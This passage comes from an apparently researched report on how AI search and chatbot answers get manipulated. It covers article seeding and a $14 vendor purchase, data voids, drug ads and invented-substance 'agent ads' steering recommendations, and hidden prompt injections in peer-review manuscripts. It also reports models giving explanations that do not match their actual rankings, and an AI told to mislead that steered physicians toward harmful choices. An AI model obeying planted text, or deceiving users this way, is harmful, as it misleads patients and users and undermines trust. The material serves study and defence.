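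Search results also change over time, and Zhang and colleagues captured them only once. Martinez cites an audit in which only 45% of the pages in Google's ordinary results were the same two months later, compared with 18% for Google's AI Overviews. In the same audit, 53% of the websites cited in AI Overviews did not appear in the ordinary top ten, so a page that looks like a good target in a Google search may not be one for Google's AI answers.

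Ordinary chatbots add one more hurdle, because they do not always search. Martinez therefore splits the chance of a citation into three parts:

P(cited) = P(search happens) × P(page retrieved, given a search) × P(page cited, given retrieval)

In one study he cites, ChatGPT answered without searching in 57.8% of runs. If a chatbot searched in only 42.2% of runs but was otherwise as susceptible as Co-STORM, it would mention the invented product in about 13% of answers instead of 30.7%.

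An experiment on the live web can still skip the retrieval step. For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published rewritten product pages online but gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the web addresses, so the AI systems did not have to find the pages themselves.

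## Who seeds AI answers on the live web, and how often it works

Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai posted articles on public websites and asked ten AI search services about them every day to test whether the services would retrieve the articles unaided. To decide where to post, they first asked each service 120 questions in March 2026 and recorded every page it cited.

### Where the citations go

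The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites. Every service cited some sites more than others, but how much more varied widely. DeepSeek's 20 most-cited sites received 20.5% of its citations, while the top 20 for Baidu's chatbot, Wenxin, received 70.8%. Two services typically shared only about a third of their top 20 sites, so an article placed to reach one service's users may never reach another's.

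Some services also favored their owners' sites. Sites that Baidu owns received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, nearly 14 times their share of the other services' citations. ByteDance owns Doubao, and its sites received 25.9% of Doubao's citations, a similar multiple of their share elsewhere. Someone trying to influence Doubao's answers could therefore start by publishing on ByteDance sites.

On average, about 13 of a service's top 20 sites accept posts from ordinary users. Liu and colleagues tried to open new accounts and publish harmless posts on 22 such platforms. On 15 of them, they rated both steps as easy or moderately hard, and 18 published posts within minutes. (This counts sites, not pages. A YouTube video that an AI system cites may well come from a broadcaster.)

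Reddit was one of the harder platforms to seed, although it was the top source for Google's AI search and Grok. New users must earn karma, points that other users award, and communities are quick to delete posts. The Cornell simulation of altered Reddit threads did not face these barriers, and the Fudan team did not use Reddit in its own experiments. Commercial operators get around these barriers with aged accounts, coordinated posting and fake engagement.

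### An invented concept, an invented keyboard and a real argument

Liu and colleagues then published nine articles on each of three topics, one per publishing platform. The first topic was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented method for preventing bubbles in spacecraft fuel tanks. The second was an invented ergonomic keyboard, and the third was a real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Every article contained made-up names and figures that appeared nowhere else, such as a 94.7% reduction in bubbles, so the team could recognize its own text in an answer.

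Eight of the ten services cited an article about the protocol within seven days. Only Qwen and DeepSeek did not. The study's most striking figure is that 62.9% of answers about the protocol cited one of the articles, but this counts a service's answers only from the day it first cited one, and leaves out the two services that never did. The team collected 1,004 answers in the week. If each topic had a third of them, the shares of all answers were roughly as follows:

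| Topic | Services that cited an article | Answers that cited an article | Answers that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 39% | 20% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 9% | 1% |
| Argument about programmers | 3 of 10 | 5% | 1% |

Thousands of other pages discuss the argument, which easily explains its weak result. Nobody else had written about the keyboard either, but people have written a great deal about keyboards in general. The questions also moved from whether this one suited a particular use to how it compared with others and whether to buy it, so the services had plenty of other material to draw on. Liu and colleagues caution that they can't isolate one cause because the three topics differ in several ways at once.

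The choice of site strongly affected whether and how soon AI search cited an article. For five obscure travel destinations, the team placed one article on a site that AI search often cites and a matching article on a site that it rarely or never cites. The article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first every time. The best of the other sites needed 20 posts before any service cited one, and a self-hosted WordPress blog had no citations after a week, even with 40 posts.

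The team deleted everything after eleven days, but Doubao was still citing the deleted protocol articles four days later. A correction or a moderator's deletion may therefore take a while to reach users.

### Ten more invented topics

To test whether the result for the protocol was a fluke, the team invented ten more topics. For each topic, they posted one article on Sohu (a Chinese news portal), one on YouTube and one on CSDN (a Chinese site for programmers). They then asked all ten services three questions per topic every day for a week, which gave 210 answers per topic.

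| Invented topic | Answers that cited an article | Answers that repeated a planted detail | Services that cited an article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photography project | 58.1% | 56.2% | 8 of 10 |
| Snack shop | 51.0% | 47.6% | 7 of 10 |
| Bookstore | 36.2% | 31.9% | 5 of 10 |
| Abstract concept | 36.2% | 34.8% | 6 of 10 |
| Soymilk shop | 35.2% | 30.5% | 5 of 10 |
| Theme park | 32.4% | 28.1% | 5 of 10 |
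| TV show | 29.5% | 24.3% | 6 of 10 |
| Toy | 22.9% | 17.6% | 4 of 10 |
| Smart-home device | 22.4% | 16.7% | 3 of 10 |
| Scented storage box | 0% | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| All topics | 32.4% | 28.8% | |

The replication's overall citation rate of 32.4% covers every answer in the week, so the fair comparison is with the protocol's 39%, not its 62.9%. The replication did slightly worse on citations and better on planted details, with a third as many articles. Its results were much less even, with the photography project reaching eight services and the storage box none, apparently because the services misread the box's name as something else.

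The three lowest rates are all for things a person might buy, which fits the poor result for the keyboard. Ten topics are too few to conclude much, but the pattern is mildly discouraging for sellers, most of whom want product recommendations. Doubao, Perplexity and Tencent's Yuanbao cited articles on the most topics. DeepSeek cited no articles on any of the ten topics, or on any of the first three.

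### What $14 buys

Liu and colleagues found 13 vendors selling generative engine optimization, eight aimed at the Chinese market and five at the English-language one. Starting prices for the English-language vendors ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month. Most vendors offered to monitor AI answers about a client and to write or rewrite content. The study's vendor-by-vendor list shows that six of the Chinese-market vendors, but none of the English-language ones, also offered to post that content across many sites.

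The team tested one Chinese vendor by posing as researchers who wanted attention for a new paper. They paid $14 to promote an invented imaging technique called PedoSAT. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites, including Sohu and the news platform Toutiao, which accepts articles only from accounts with an established following. The vendor's accounts had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the Sohu posts and repeated the planted terms.

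This was one purchase and one citation, on a subject nobody else had written about. It shows that publication is cheap and fast, but not that $14 would get drug C recommended over drug A.

Governments spend much more. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website for a supposed American think tank that published about a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days and none with a named author. The Guardian had reported that the aim was to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, an advertising firm built the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. If the site was new, the WordPress result gives some reason to doubt that AI search would cite it often. The $14 vendor's use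 of old accounts on popular sites may have been more effective.

### Data voids

A *data void* is a topic that almost nobody has written about. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd first described the problem in ordinary search engines. When news breaks, for instance, people start searching before reliable reports exist, and whoever publishes first supplies the results.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids and filled each with a single web page. Some pages attached a false claim to a recent event, such as a reason why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red. Others defined a made-up term, gave an outdated term a new meaning, renamed a familiar idea ("dual proof login" for two-factor authentication) or supported an invented conspiracy theory. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro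 about each void in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone, and collected 504 answers.

The planted page turned up in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a citation. Where the researchers hosted the page made the biggest difference:

| Host of the planted page | Answers in which the page turned up |
|---|---|
| Established site, more than six years old | 56% |
| New site that the researchers submitted to Google | 29% |
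| New site left for search engines to discover | 0% |

Even with no competition, a page on an unknown site had no effect until a search engine had indexed it. Pages with statistics, citations and an early summary did no better than pages without them, although the test was too small to rule out a modest effect. False claims about recent events did best and conspiracy theories did worst, perhaps because loaded questions lead to more cautious answers.

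Asking skeptically did little to keep planted pages out of answers. Skeptical questions brought up the planted page 28% of the time, compared with 31% for neutral ones. Among answers that drew on a planted page, 41% of those to skeptical questions expressed some doubt about it, compared with 16% of those to neutral questions. Nearly three-quarters of all answers that drew on a planted page carried no warning.

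Every question in the experiment already contained the invented term or claim. A parent might ask such a question after reading a fake supplement's name in a forum, but the experiment did not test general questions, such as which supplements are safe for children. Guerra and colleagues call this earlier exposure to the term or claim priming, and assume that it has worked.

Drug companies know how to use priming. The maker of drug C could coin a phrase such as "overnight kidney strain", publish a few pages about it and have its representatives mention it to doctors over lunch. A doctor who later typed the phrase into an AI system would get an answer based mostly on the company's pages. The company could influence that answer more easily than the answer to which drug is best, a question many other pages already address.

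### Why invented topics overstate the danger

Researchers use invented topics so they can trace their influence without harming anyone. If the Cactus Gravity Protocol appears in an AI answer, it can only have come from their articles. But influencing answers about an invented topic is much easier than the task most interested parties face.

On an invented topic, the planted pages are the only relevant ones, so an AI system has to use them or report that it found nothing. On the four-drug question, the drug C page would compete with guidelines, trial reports and reviews for exposure and uptake.

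No service could have described the protocol before the articles appeared, so every later description of it counts as an effect. But success on a contested question, such as the one about junior programmers, requires a service to change its conclusion, and Liu and colleagues did not measure whether any did.

A fake disease called bixonimania illustrates the difference. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented it in early 2024 as an eyelid condition caused by screens. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review) about it. One preprint included thanks to a colleague aboard the Starship Enterprise, and at least one included a statement that the entire paper was made up. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini was attributing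 it to blue light, according to a Nature report summarized in Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

But when Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested real conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light, she said in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Genuine sources already covered sore eyelids, but not the invented disease name.

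Other researchers cited the preprints, and one peer-reviewed article described bixonimania as an emerging condition. An AI system that searched for independent support would then have found some.

None of the experiments measures how much harder it is to influence answers on a contested topic. Guerra and colleagues did not plant pages on well-covered topics, partly because it would be unethical to add false claims to a subject like vaccines. One of their 56 pages did attach a silly claim about acrylic nails to a heavily reported subject, the Jeffrey Epstein case, and the claim appeared in one of nine answers. The Fudan figures of 39% for the protocol and 5% for the argument about programmers are probably the best available guide, but each rests on one topic.

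### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known campaign aimed at chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites run from Moscow. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and targeted AI systems more than human readers. Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites.

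NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got much lower figures a few weeks later. Working from Britain and Switzerland, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions repeatedly and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim, 8% cited a Pravda site, and four answers (1%) did both.

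The citations came from narrow questions. Five of the 13 questions were NewsGuard's and produced 14 of the 34 answers that cited the network. Another 20 came from five questions that the researchers modeled on obscure Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia. The other three questions concerned well-known false claims that the press had already debunked, and apparently produced no citations of the network. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when they can find little else, and that the network's large volume of articles has not corrupted chatbots generally.

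They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The first two criticisms seem fair. The third is harder to assess. NewsGuard's published figures do separate repeating from debunking, but outsiders can't check how it sorted the answers without seeing them.

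The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap, but perhaps not all. Even on the five questions taken from NewsGuard, only about 9% of the answers in the later audit cited a Pravda site. The two figures are not quite comparable, since a chatbot can repeat a claim without citing the network. The later audit also covered four chatbots instead of ten and used a small part of NewsGuard's test.

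Counting citations of Pravda's websites can also miss some of the network's influence, because chatbots can draw on its social media posts instead. The Decoder reported that in a later NewsGuard test, six of ten chatbots repeated a false story about the speaker of Moldova's parliament, and Copilot relied on the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform, rather than its websites.

The two sides disagree less about the mechanism than their titles suggest. Ridl, a site that covers Russian politics, points out that both findings fit the same account, in which propaganda gets into AI answers on subjects that few others cover. The experiments with invented topics show that a campaign can manipulate answers by filling data voids, although Alyukov and colleagues present voids as an alternative to deliberate manipulation. Their evidence does count against the stronger claim that the network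 can change answers on any subject through sheer volume.

A newer test also found more resistance than NewsGuard's first one. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and it and NPR asked six chatbots two questions about each. In July 2026 the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Ordinary search engines failed to challenge a false story more often than the chatbots did. A search engine counted as failing if every relevant link on the first page repeated the story. The AI summaries above search results also did worse than the chatbots. Google's debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed on most of those for which it appeared.

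These numbers do not establish a trend, because the stories and chatbots differed from those in 2025. Google also objected, correctly, that few people ask such questions. That objection applies to all of these audits, which measure what happens when someone asks about a false story but not how often people ask.

Some failures were partial. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The source was a fake video that pro-Russian sites had spread. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

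NPR, NewsGuard, and Alyukov and colleagues all asked their questions in English, and the results may be worse in other languages. NPR cites a study in Nature in which AI models described China's government more favorably when researchers asked the same questions in Chinese rather than English. The researchers found similar patterns for other countries with little press freedom, where a government can limit critical reporting as well as publish its own material.

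## How advertisements and authoritative text change what a model recommends

Most of the experiments with planted pages counted how often a page turned up in AI answers. A drug company cares more about whether the model recommends its drug instead of a competitor's. Researchers can measure this most directly by skipping the search and putting the text into the model's context. The text is then certain to reach the model, so any change in the recommendation can be attributed to it.

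### A labeled advertisement before a clinical case

Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested whether drug advertisements change the treatments that models recommend, in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. According to *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026), the team gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Each case came either alone or directly after a real drug advertisement, with the same patient details and treatment options. The team analyzed 258,559 responses.

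In the main experiment of Jeannot's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), the model had to choose among four drugs for a given patient. The advertisement was labeled as paid and described the product without telling the model to recommend it, so the experiment tested ordinary promotion, not prompt injection.

The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and in 47.6% with it. The difference of about 12.6 percentage points is uptake in the strict sense, because it leaves out the recommendations that the drug would have received anyway. As an odds ratio, it is

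(0.476 ÷ 0.524) ÷ (0.35 ÷ 0.65) ≈ 1.69

which happens to be almost the same as the 1.70 for doctors who had accepted a meal promoting nebivolol. The AI figure is much better evidence of cause, since the researchers decided which cases came with an advertisement, while companies choose which doctors to feed.

The effect varied widely between developers. Jeannot reports increases of more than 20 points for all three Gemini models and of 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models in the test (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) showed no clear effect. These were the versions available in February 2026, and all three developers have since released newer models. Still, the differences suggest that a model can read an advertisement in the same input as the question without being swayed by it.

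In four combinations of model and case, the share of responses recommending the advertised drug rose from 0% to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug that doctors also use for heart failure. Such a jump may not take much persuasion. A model often gives the same answer to a multiple-choice question every time, so if it only slightly prefers one drug, a small influence can change its answer in every run.

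Readers had little warning that an advertisement might have influenced an answer. When the models explained their choices in free text, only 29.9% of responses mentioned the advertisement, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Responses that chose the promoted drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other responses. Part of that gap is natural, since anyone defending a drug will mention its strengths. The models' stated confidence did not change.

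The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs, which is reassuring about patients' immediate safety. The result is less reassuring about commercial influence, because the advertisements shifted the models' choices among acceptable drugs, where drug companies mostly compete. Omar told Shryock that the influence "could be easy to miss" because the answers still looked medically sound. A model would get a perfect score both before and after the advertisement on a test that checks only whether its recommendation follows the guidelines.

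It is less clear how often drug advertising reaches a model this way. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it planned to put advertisements in ChatGPT, but an advertisement on the user's screen can't affect the answer unless the software also passes its text to the model. Drugmakers also seem to have been slow to buy advertising space. *Pharma in Google AI Mode*, a report by Adthena, which tracks search advertising, found no advertisement from a major drug manufacturer among 50,000 US placements in Google's AI Mode in August 2026.

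Promotional text probably reaches models more often through ordinary web pages, where it usually has no label. The Mount Sinai study did not test this route. Each conversation contained one advertisement and one question, with no guidelines or trial reports from a search for the model to weigh against the advertisement.

### Hospital notes and Reddit posts

In a February 2026 study, also in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar and another group of colleagues tested false medical claims presented in more trustworthy forms than advertisements, which are openly meant to persuade.

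Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study that tested models with three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written and checked. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms", and several models accepted the advice. The full study covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, although Mount Sinai's press release gives nine models and more than a million prompts.

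Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that models accepted false medical claims about 32% of the time overall. They accepted almost 47% of the false claims in hospital notes and 9% of those from Reddit. OpenAI's GPT models did best, while the worst model accepted 63.6% of false claims. Models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones.

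Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that the style of a claim affects these models more than its accuracy does. The gap between 47% and 9% supports this less than it appears to, because the claims differed as well as the style. Common myths circulate along with their debunkings, so a model's training data probably includes both. The false lines in the hospital notes were new, and a note about one patient may depart from usual practice for a good reason. A fair comparison would put the same claim in both a hospital note and a Reddit post.

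Another part of the study did hold the claim fixed. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers posed each prompt once in neutral wording and ten more times, each with a different faulty argument, such as circular reasoning. Most of these arguments made the models less likely to accept the claim, but appeals to authority made them more likely to accept it, as when the prompt came from someone who claimed to be a senior clinician and endorsed the recommendation.

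Wording therefore matters, but crude persuasion can backfire. The maker of drug C would do better with the restrained tone of a journal article than with an emotional appeal. A ghostwritten review would be more likely than a Reddit comment both to reach the model and to be treated as reliable.

### Familiar brands

Models also favor some products when their input contains no promotion. In October 2026, *Nature Health* published a study of this tendency by Junya Sato, Daiju Ueda and colleagues at Osaka Metropolitan University and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) reports that the researchers created more than 177,000 fictional patients covering 123 combinations of a disease and an active ingredient. Five models recommended products for each patient, giving about 880,000 responses, according to *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中*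 (2026), a release from JST, the Japanese agency that funded the work.

The prompt specified the active ingredient, so the models were choosing between versions of the same drug, such as a brand and its generic copies. US regulators had approved an average of 5.5 products for each ingredient, but a single product received an average of 97.5% of first-choice recommendations. The favored products were mostly brand-name drugs that ranked high in Google's results or had their own Wikipedia pages. The models tended to pass over recently approved products and those doctors prescribed most, and some recommended products no longer on sale (Pace, 2026, *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi*).

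Wanjek reports that following the models' choices would have added $55.6 million a year to the cost of the prescriptions in the analysis, roughly eleven times the original total, which was therefore about $5 million. The real increase would probably be smaller, because US pharmacists routinely replace brand-name drugs with generics. Asking the models for cheaper or generic products helped somewhat, but the recommendations stayed concentrated on a few products.

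The question's wording may also have encouraged brand names, since the researchers asked for products and generic products often have no distinctive name. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, examined how models referred to the antidepressant sertraline when they recommended it. Most answers used only the generic name. The brand name appeared, alone or beside the generic one, more often in answers to patients (35%) than in answers to caregivers (29%) or clinicians (17%).

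The link with Google and Wikipedia also does not show that marketing caused the preference. A drug sold for twenty years has been advertised more than a newer one, but it has also been studied, prescribed and written about more.

Models' knowledge of drugs is similarly imbalanced. *LABEL* (2026) found that general prose mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as the limits on its safe use, while the official FDA label does not have this imbalance. The models' knowledge matched the pattern in general prose. *LABEL* proposes to trace the connection directly by counting how often each fact appears in the training data of OLMo-2, which the model's developers have released.

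A model already has these preferences before it reads any planted text. In the earlier calculation, the model recommended drug C in 25% of runs before the drug's maker published anything. That figure might be much higher for a famous brand, and a page promoting a little-known competitor would have to overcome the model's preference for that brand.

### Advertisements written for agents

Sellers can also design promotion for AI agents. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no false statement on the product's own page. The seller adds a true but odd sentence to a listing, such as "Does not contain blizyester", which names a substance that does not exist. An agent comparing products may search the web for the word and find pages the seller has planted, which link blizyester to dementia. The agent then favors the one product listed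 as free of it.

The method relies on behavior that developers want. A model should take new concepts seriously, because the world changes after its training ends, and it should protect users from harm and give them a clear recommendation. The researchers call this an "on-policy" attack because no single step breaks the model's rules. The product page also breaks few rules, and none of the 15 platforms they surveyed protected agents from content designed to steer them.

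The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on lists of beauty products, supplements, jobs and rental homes. The model ranked seven items, one of which contained an odd sentence. The researchers ran 250 trials for each combination of model, list type and condition, and measured how often that item ranked in the top two.

| What the model received besides the odd sentence | Effect on the item's chance of reaching the top two |
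|---|---|
| Nothing | Little or none |
| A warning about the invented substance in the user's message, before the list | Large for almost every model and type of list |
| The same warning in the user's message, after the list | Smaller for most models on at least one type of list |
| The same warning as a search result, after the list | Clear on most lists for the two Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro; generally little or none for the others |

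The weaker effect of search results probably comes from training models to give text from tools less weight than the user's own words. The Mount Sinai study put the advertisement in the question itself, so the same promotional text might have influenced the models less if it had arrived as a search result.

The susceptible models differ somewhat from those in the Mount Sinai study, where advanced Claude models resisted labeled drug advertisements. Here, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8 were among the easiest to steer with an invented warning. The studies tested different Claude versions, so the comparison is rough, but a model that discounts text labeled as an advertisement may still act on text that looks like safety information.

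The method also requires the agent to search for the invented word. Within each company's pair of models, the stronger one searched more often, and both Claude models searched readily. The models most affected by the warning were therefore also among the most likely to search for the word. The measured search rates are minimums, because the researchers allowed only one search per task.

Most of the models treated the invented substances as real when they explained their rankings. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version mostly ignored the strange sentence or took it for awkward writing. About 30% of the explanations that mentioned the invented concept implied a change in ranking that did not match the actual one. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 called the warning fabricated and promoted the item anyway.

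Telling models to distrust unfamiliar words could make them ignore real warnings about new substances. When asked directly whether the invented concepts and warnings were real, most models almost always identified them as fake. But the models had much more trouble telling invented concepts from real ones that had appeared since February 2026. Given one of each, they rated the real one as more likely to exist only 56% to 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

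This method creates a data void within a contested question. Thousands of pages may discuss which face cream is best, but only the seller's discuss blizyester. Guerra and colleagues assumed that someone had already led the user to ask about an invented term, whereas here the listing leads the agent to it. The maker of drug C could truthfully write that its drug does not cause "overnight kidney strain", without needing a representative to mention the phrase to a doctor.

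However, Davidson and colleagues simulated the search, and the method depended on that search returning the warning. When the search found nothing, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the item about as they would have without the odd sentence. On the live web, a search engine would have to index the planted page before an agent could find it. The agents ranked items but did not buy any.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which tested 12 chat models for a tendency to recommend sponsored products, suggests that users can sometimes undo commercial steering themselves. When the user added a roughly thirty-token request for a comparison table, the effect of sponsorship disappeared in every model, except when the sponsored products were harmful. Comparing those with similar products doesn't help.

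This is a strong result for such a simple measure, and a doctor could easily ask for a table of all four blood-pressure drugs. But the model would fill in the table from the same documents. If the page about drug C leaves out the trial in which the drug did no better than drug A, and no other page in the context mentions that trial, the table will omit the trial too.

### OpenEvidence

Clinicians have taken up AI tools for these questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 *JAMA* study of how 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and clinicians submitted 270 million queries over that period. Just over half of the queries were about clinical decisions, particularly treatment, and many clinicians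 asked about fields outside their own specialty.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors considers it bad practice to sell an advertisement so that it appears beside an article on the same product. EBSCO cites this guidance and writes that certain AI tools for clinicians now sell advertisements this way. EBSCO has a commercial reason to raise the matter, since it sells a competing reference tool by subscription, but the concern is reasonable. A doctor who asks about blood-pressure drugs is the person a company that makes one most wants to reach.

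A rule that separates advertisements from answers could keep an advertisement from influencing the model by showing it only on the screen, but the doctor might still respond to it. If the advertisement's text also enters the model's context, the Mount Sinai results become relevant, although that study did not include specialist medical tools. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the text enters the context, because they would need to see everything the model receives. It would also help to know how much of OpenEvidence's income comes from drug companies, and how precisely those companies can choose which questions their advertisements appear beside.

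A selectively reported trial can influence a model's answer even if its sponsor buys no advertising, so completely separating advertising from answers would not prevent influence through documents.

### Would a doctor notice?

Companies that sell AI tools to clinicians often stress that the doctor makes the final decision. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested how much protection that offers.

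The study included 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. They made decisions about diagnosis and treatment on anonymized real cases with help from an AI system. Without knowing it, each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, one to steer them toward the correct option and the other to steer them toward a harmful one. A panel of experts had agreed on both options in advance.

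| | AI instructed to help | AI instructed to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected from the misleading AI. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with it, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

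The AI in this experiment was instructed to mislead and was not given planted documents, so the 49% does not estimate what a planted page about drug C could do. A model told to deceive can adapt its arguments to each objection and keep pushing throughout the conversation. Reading a biased page would not give a model that goal, and the model might well mention the other drugs if the doctor asked. The experiment was also a simulation, without the colleagues, pharmacists and nurses who sometimes catch a bad order in a real hospital.

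In other respects the physicians had an easier task than the doctor with the four-drug question. They were working in their own field, while OpenEvidence's users often are not. The misleading AI also pushed them toward choices that experts had judged harmful, which gave them errors they could detect. In the Mount Sinai study, the advertisements mostly moved the model from one acceptable drug to another, so a doctor who checked the recommendation against a guideline would have found nothing wrong.

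Review can still weaken the influence, because doctors don't follow every recommendation. Suppose promotional text for drug C reaches the context in 40% of runs, raises the chance of a recommendation by 12.6 points when it does, and doctors follow half of the recommendations it adds. (The first and last of these figures are made up.) The increase in prescriptions is then

0.40 × 12.6 × 0.5 ≈ 2.5 percentage points

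or about 25 more prescriptions for drug C per 1,000 patients. In this example, the doctors' review halves the effect even though no doctor has detected the promotion. They simply preferred another drug for half of those patients. The other 25 patients receive a drug that their doctor considered and approved, and nothing in any one of those answers would show that the promotional text had made the difference.

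## How hidden instructions and planted memories steer agents

Prompt injection gives a model an order, whereas advertisements, false claims and one-sided trial reports give it something to weigh when it compares drugs. If a page falsely reports that a national guideline recommends drug C, a model can look up the guideline and find the error. A hidden instruction for AI systems to rank drug C first contains no evidence to check. It works only if the model treats the page's author as entitled to give it instructions.

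An attacker can also do more with an injected instruction than with a false claim. A lie about drug C matters only when someone is choosing a drug, but the attacker can instruct the system to do anything it is able to do, such as forward the user's email.

At first, most people who tried prompt injection typed the commands themselves to get around their chatbot's rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which a third party puts commands in a web page or email that someone else's AI system reads. The researchers hid commands in a web page's code and opened the page beside Microsoft's Bing Chat. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it followed such prompts when they came from the page. Because the researchers opened the page themselves, Bing Chat was certain to be exposed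 to the commands. They gave demonstrations, not success rates.

A language model receives all its input as one stream of text, so it has no built-in way to tell a quoted command from a real one. If a security article quotes an injected command, a model summarizing the article should mention the command without obeying it. But a model can't ignore every command in a document, since people often ask agents to follow the steps in a manual. The right response depends on who wrote the text and what the user wants, and the model can't determine either from the text alone. Developers train models to make this judgment, with uneven results.

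### Hidden requests for praise in research papers

Journals and conferences ask scientists to review papers before accepting them, and some reviewers hand the job to a chatbot, often against the rules. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that authors had begun hiding instructions to these chatbots in their papers. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such manuscripts on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. The instructions were in white text or tiny type. Ten manuscripts contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The instructions in the other three listed which strengths the AI should praise and which trivial weaknesses it should admit.

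One author defended the text as a trap for reviewers who break the rules. Lin replies that a neutral instruction would have caught them just as well, but all of these favored the author. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, so some authors probably copied them. The count of 18 is a minimum, because an author can hide text in the version sent to reviewers and delete it before posting the paper publicly.

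Lin found no hidden instructions in published papers at the time, but some have since turned up. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a case in a biomechanics journal published by Taylor & Francis, which has retracted the paper. The publisher said the hidden phrases breached its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Outside publishing, Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions in US court filings and, when caught, hid more.

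These cases show that people are trying the technique, but not that it changed any decision. The best evidence that hidden text works in real use comes from conference organizers who used it on their own reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the International Conference on Machine Learning hid an instruction in every submitted paper. It told any AI system to include in its review two phrases that the organizers had picked at random from a list of 170,000. The organizers caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI.

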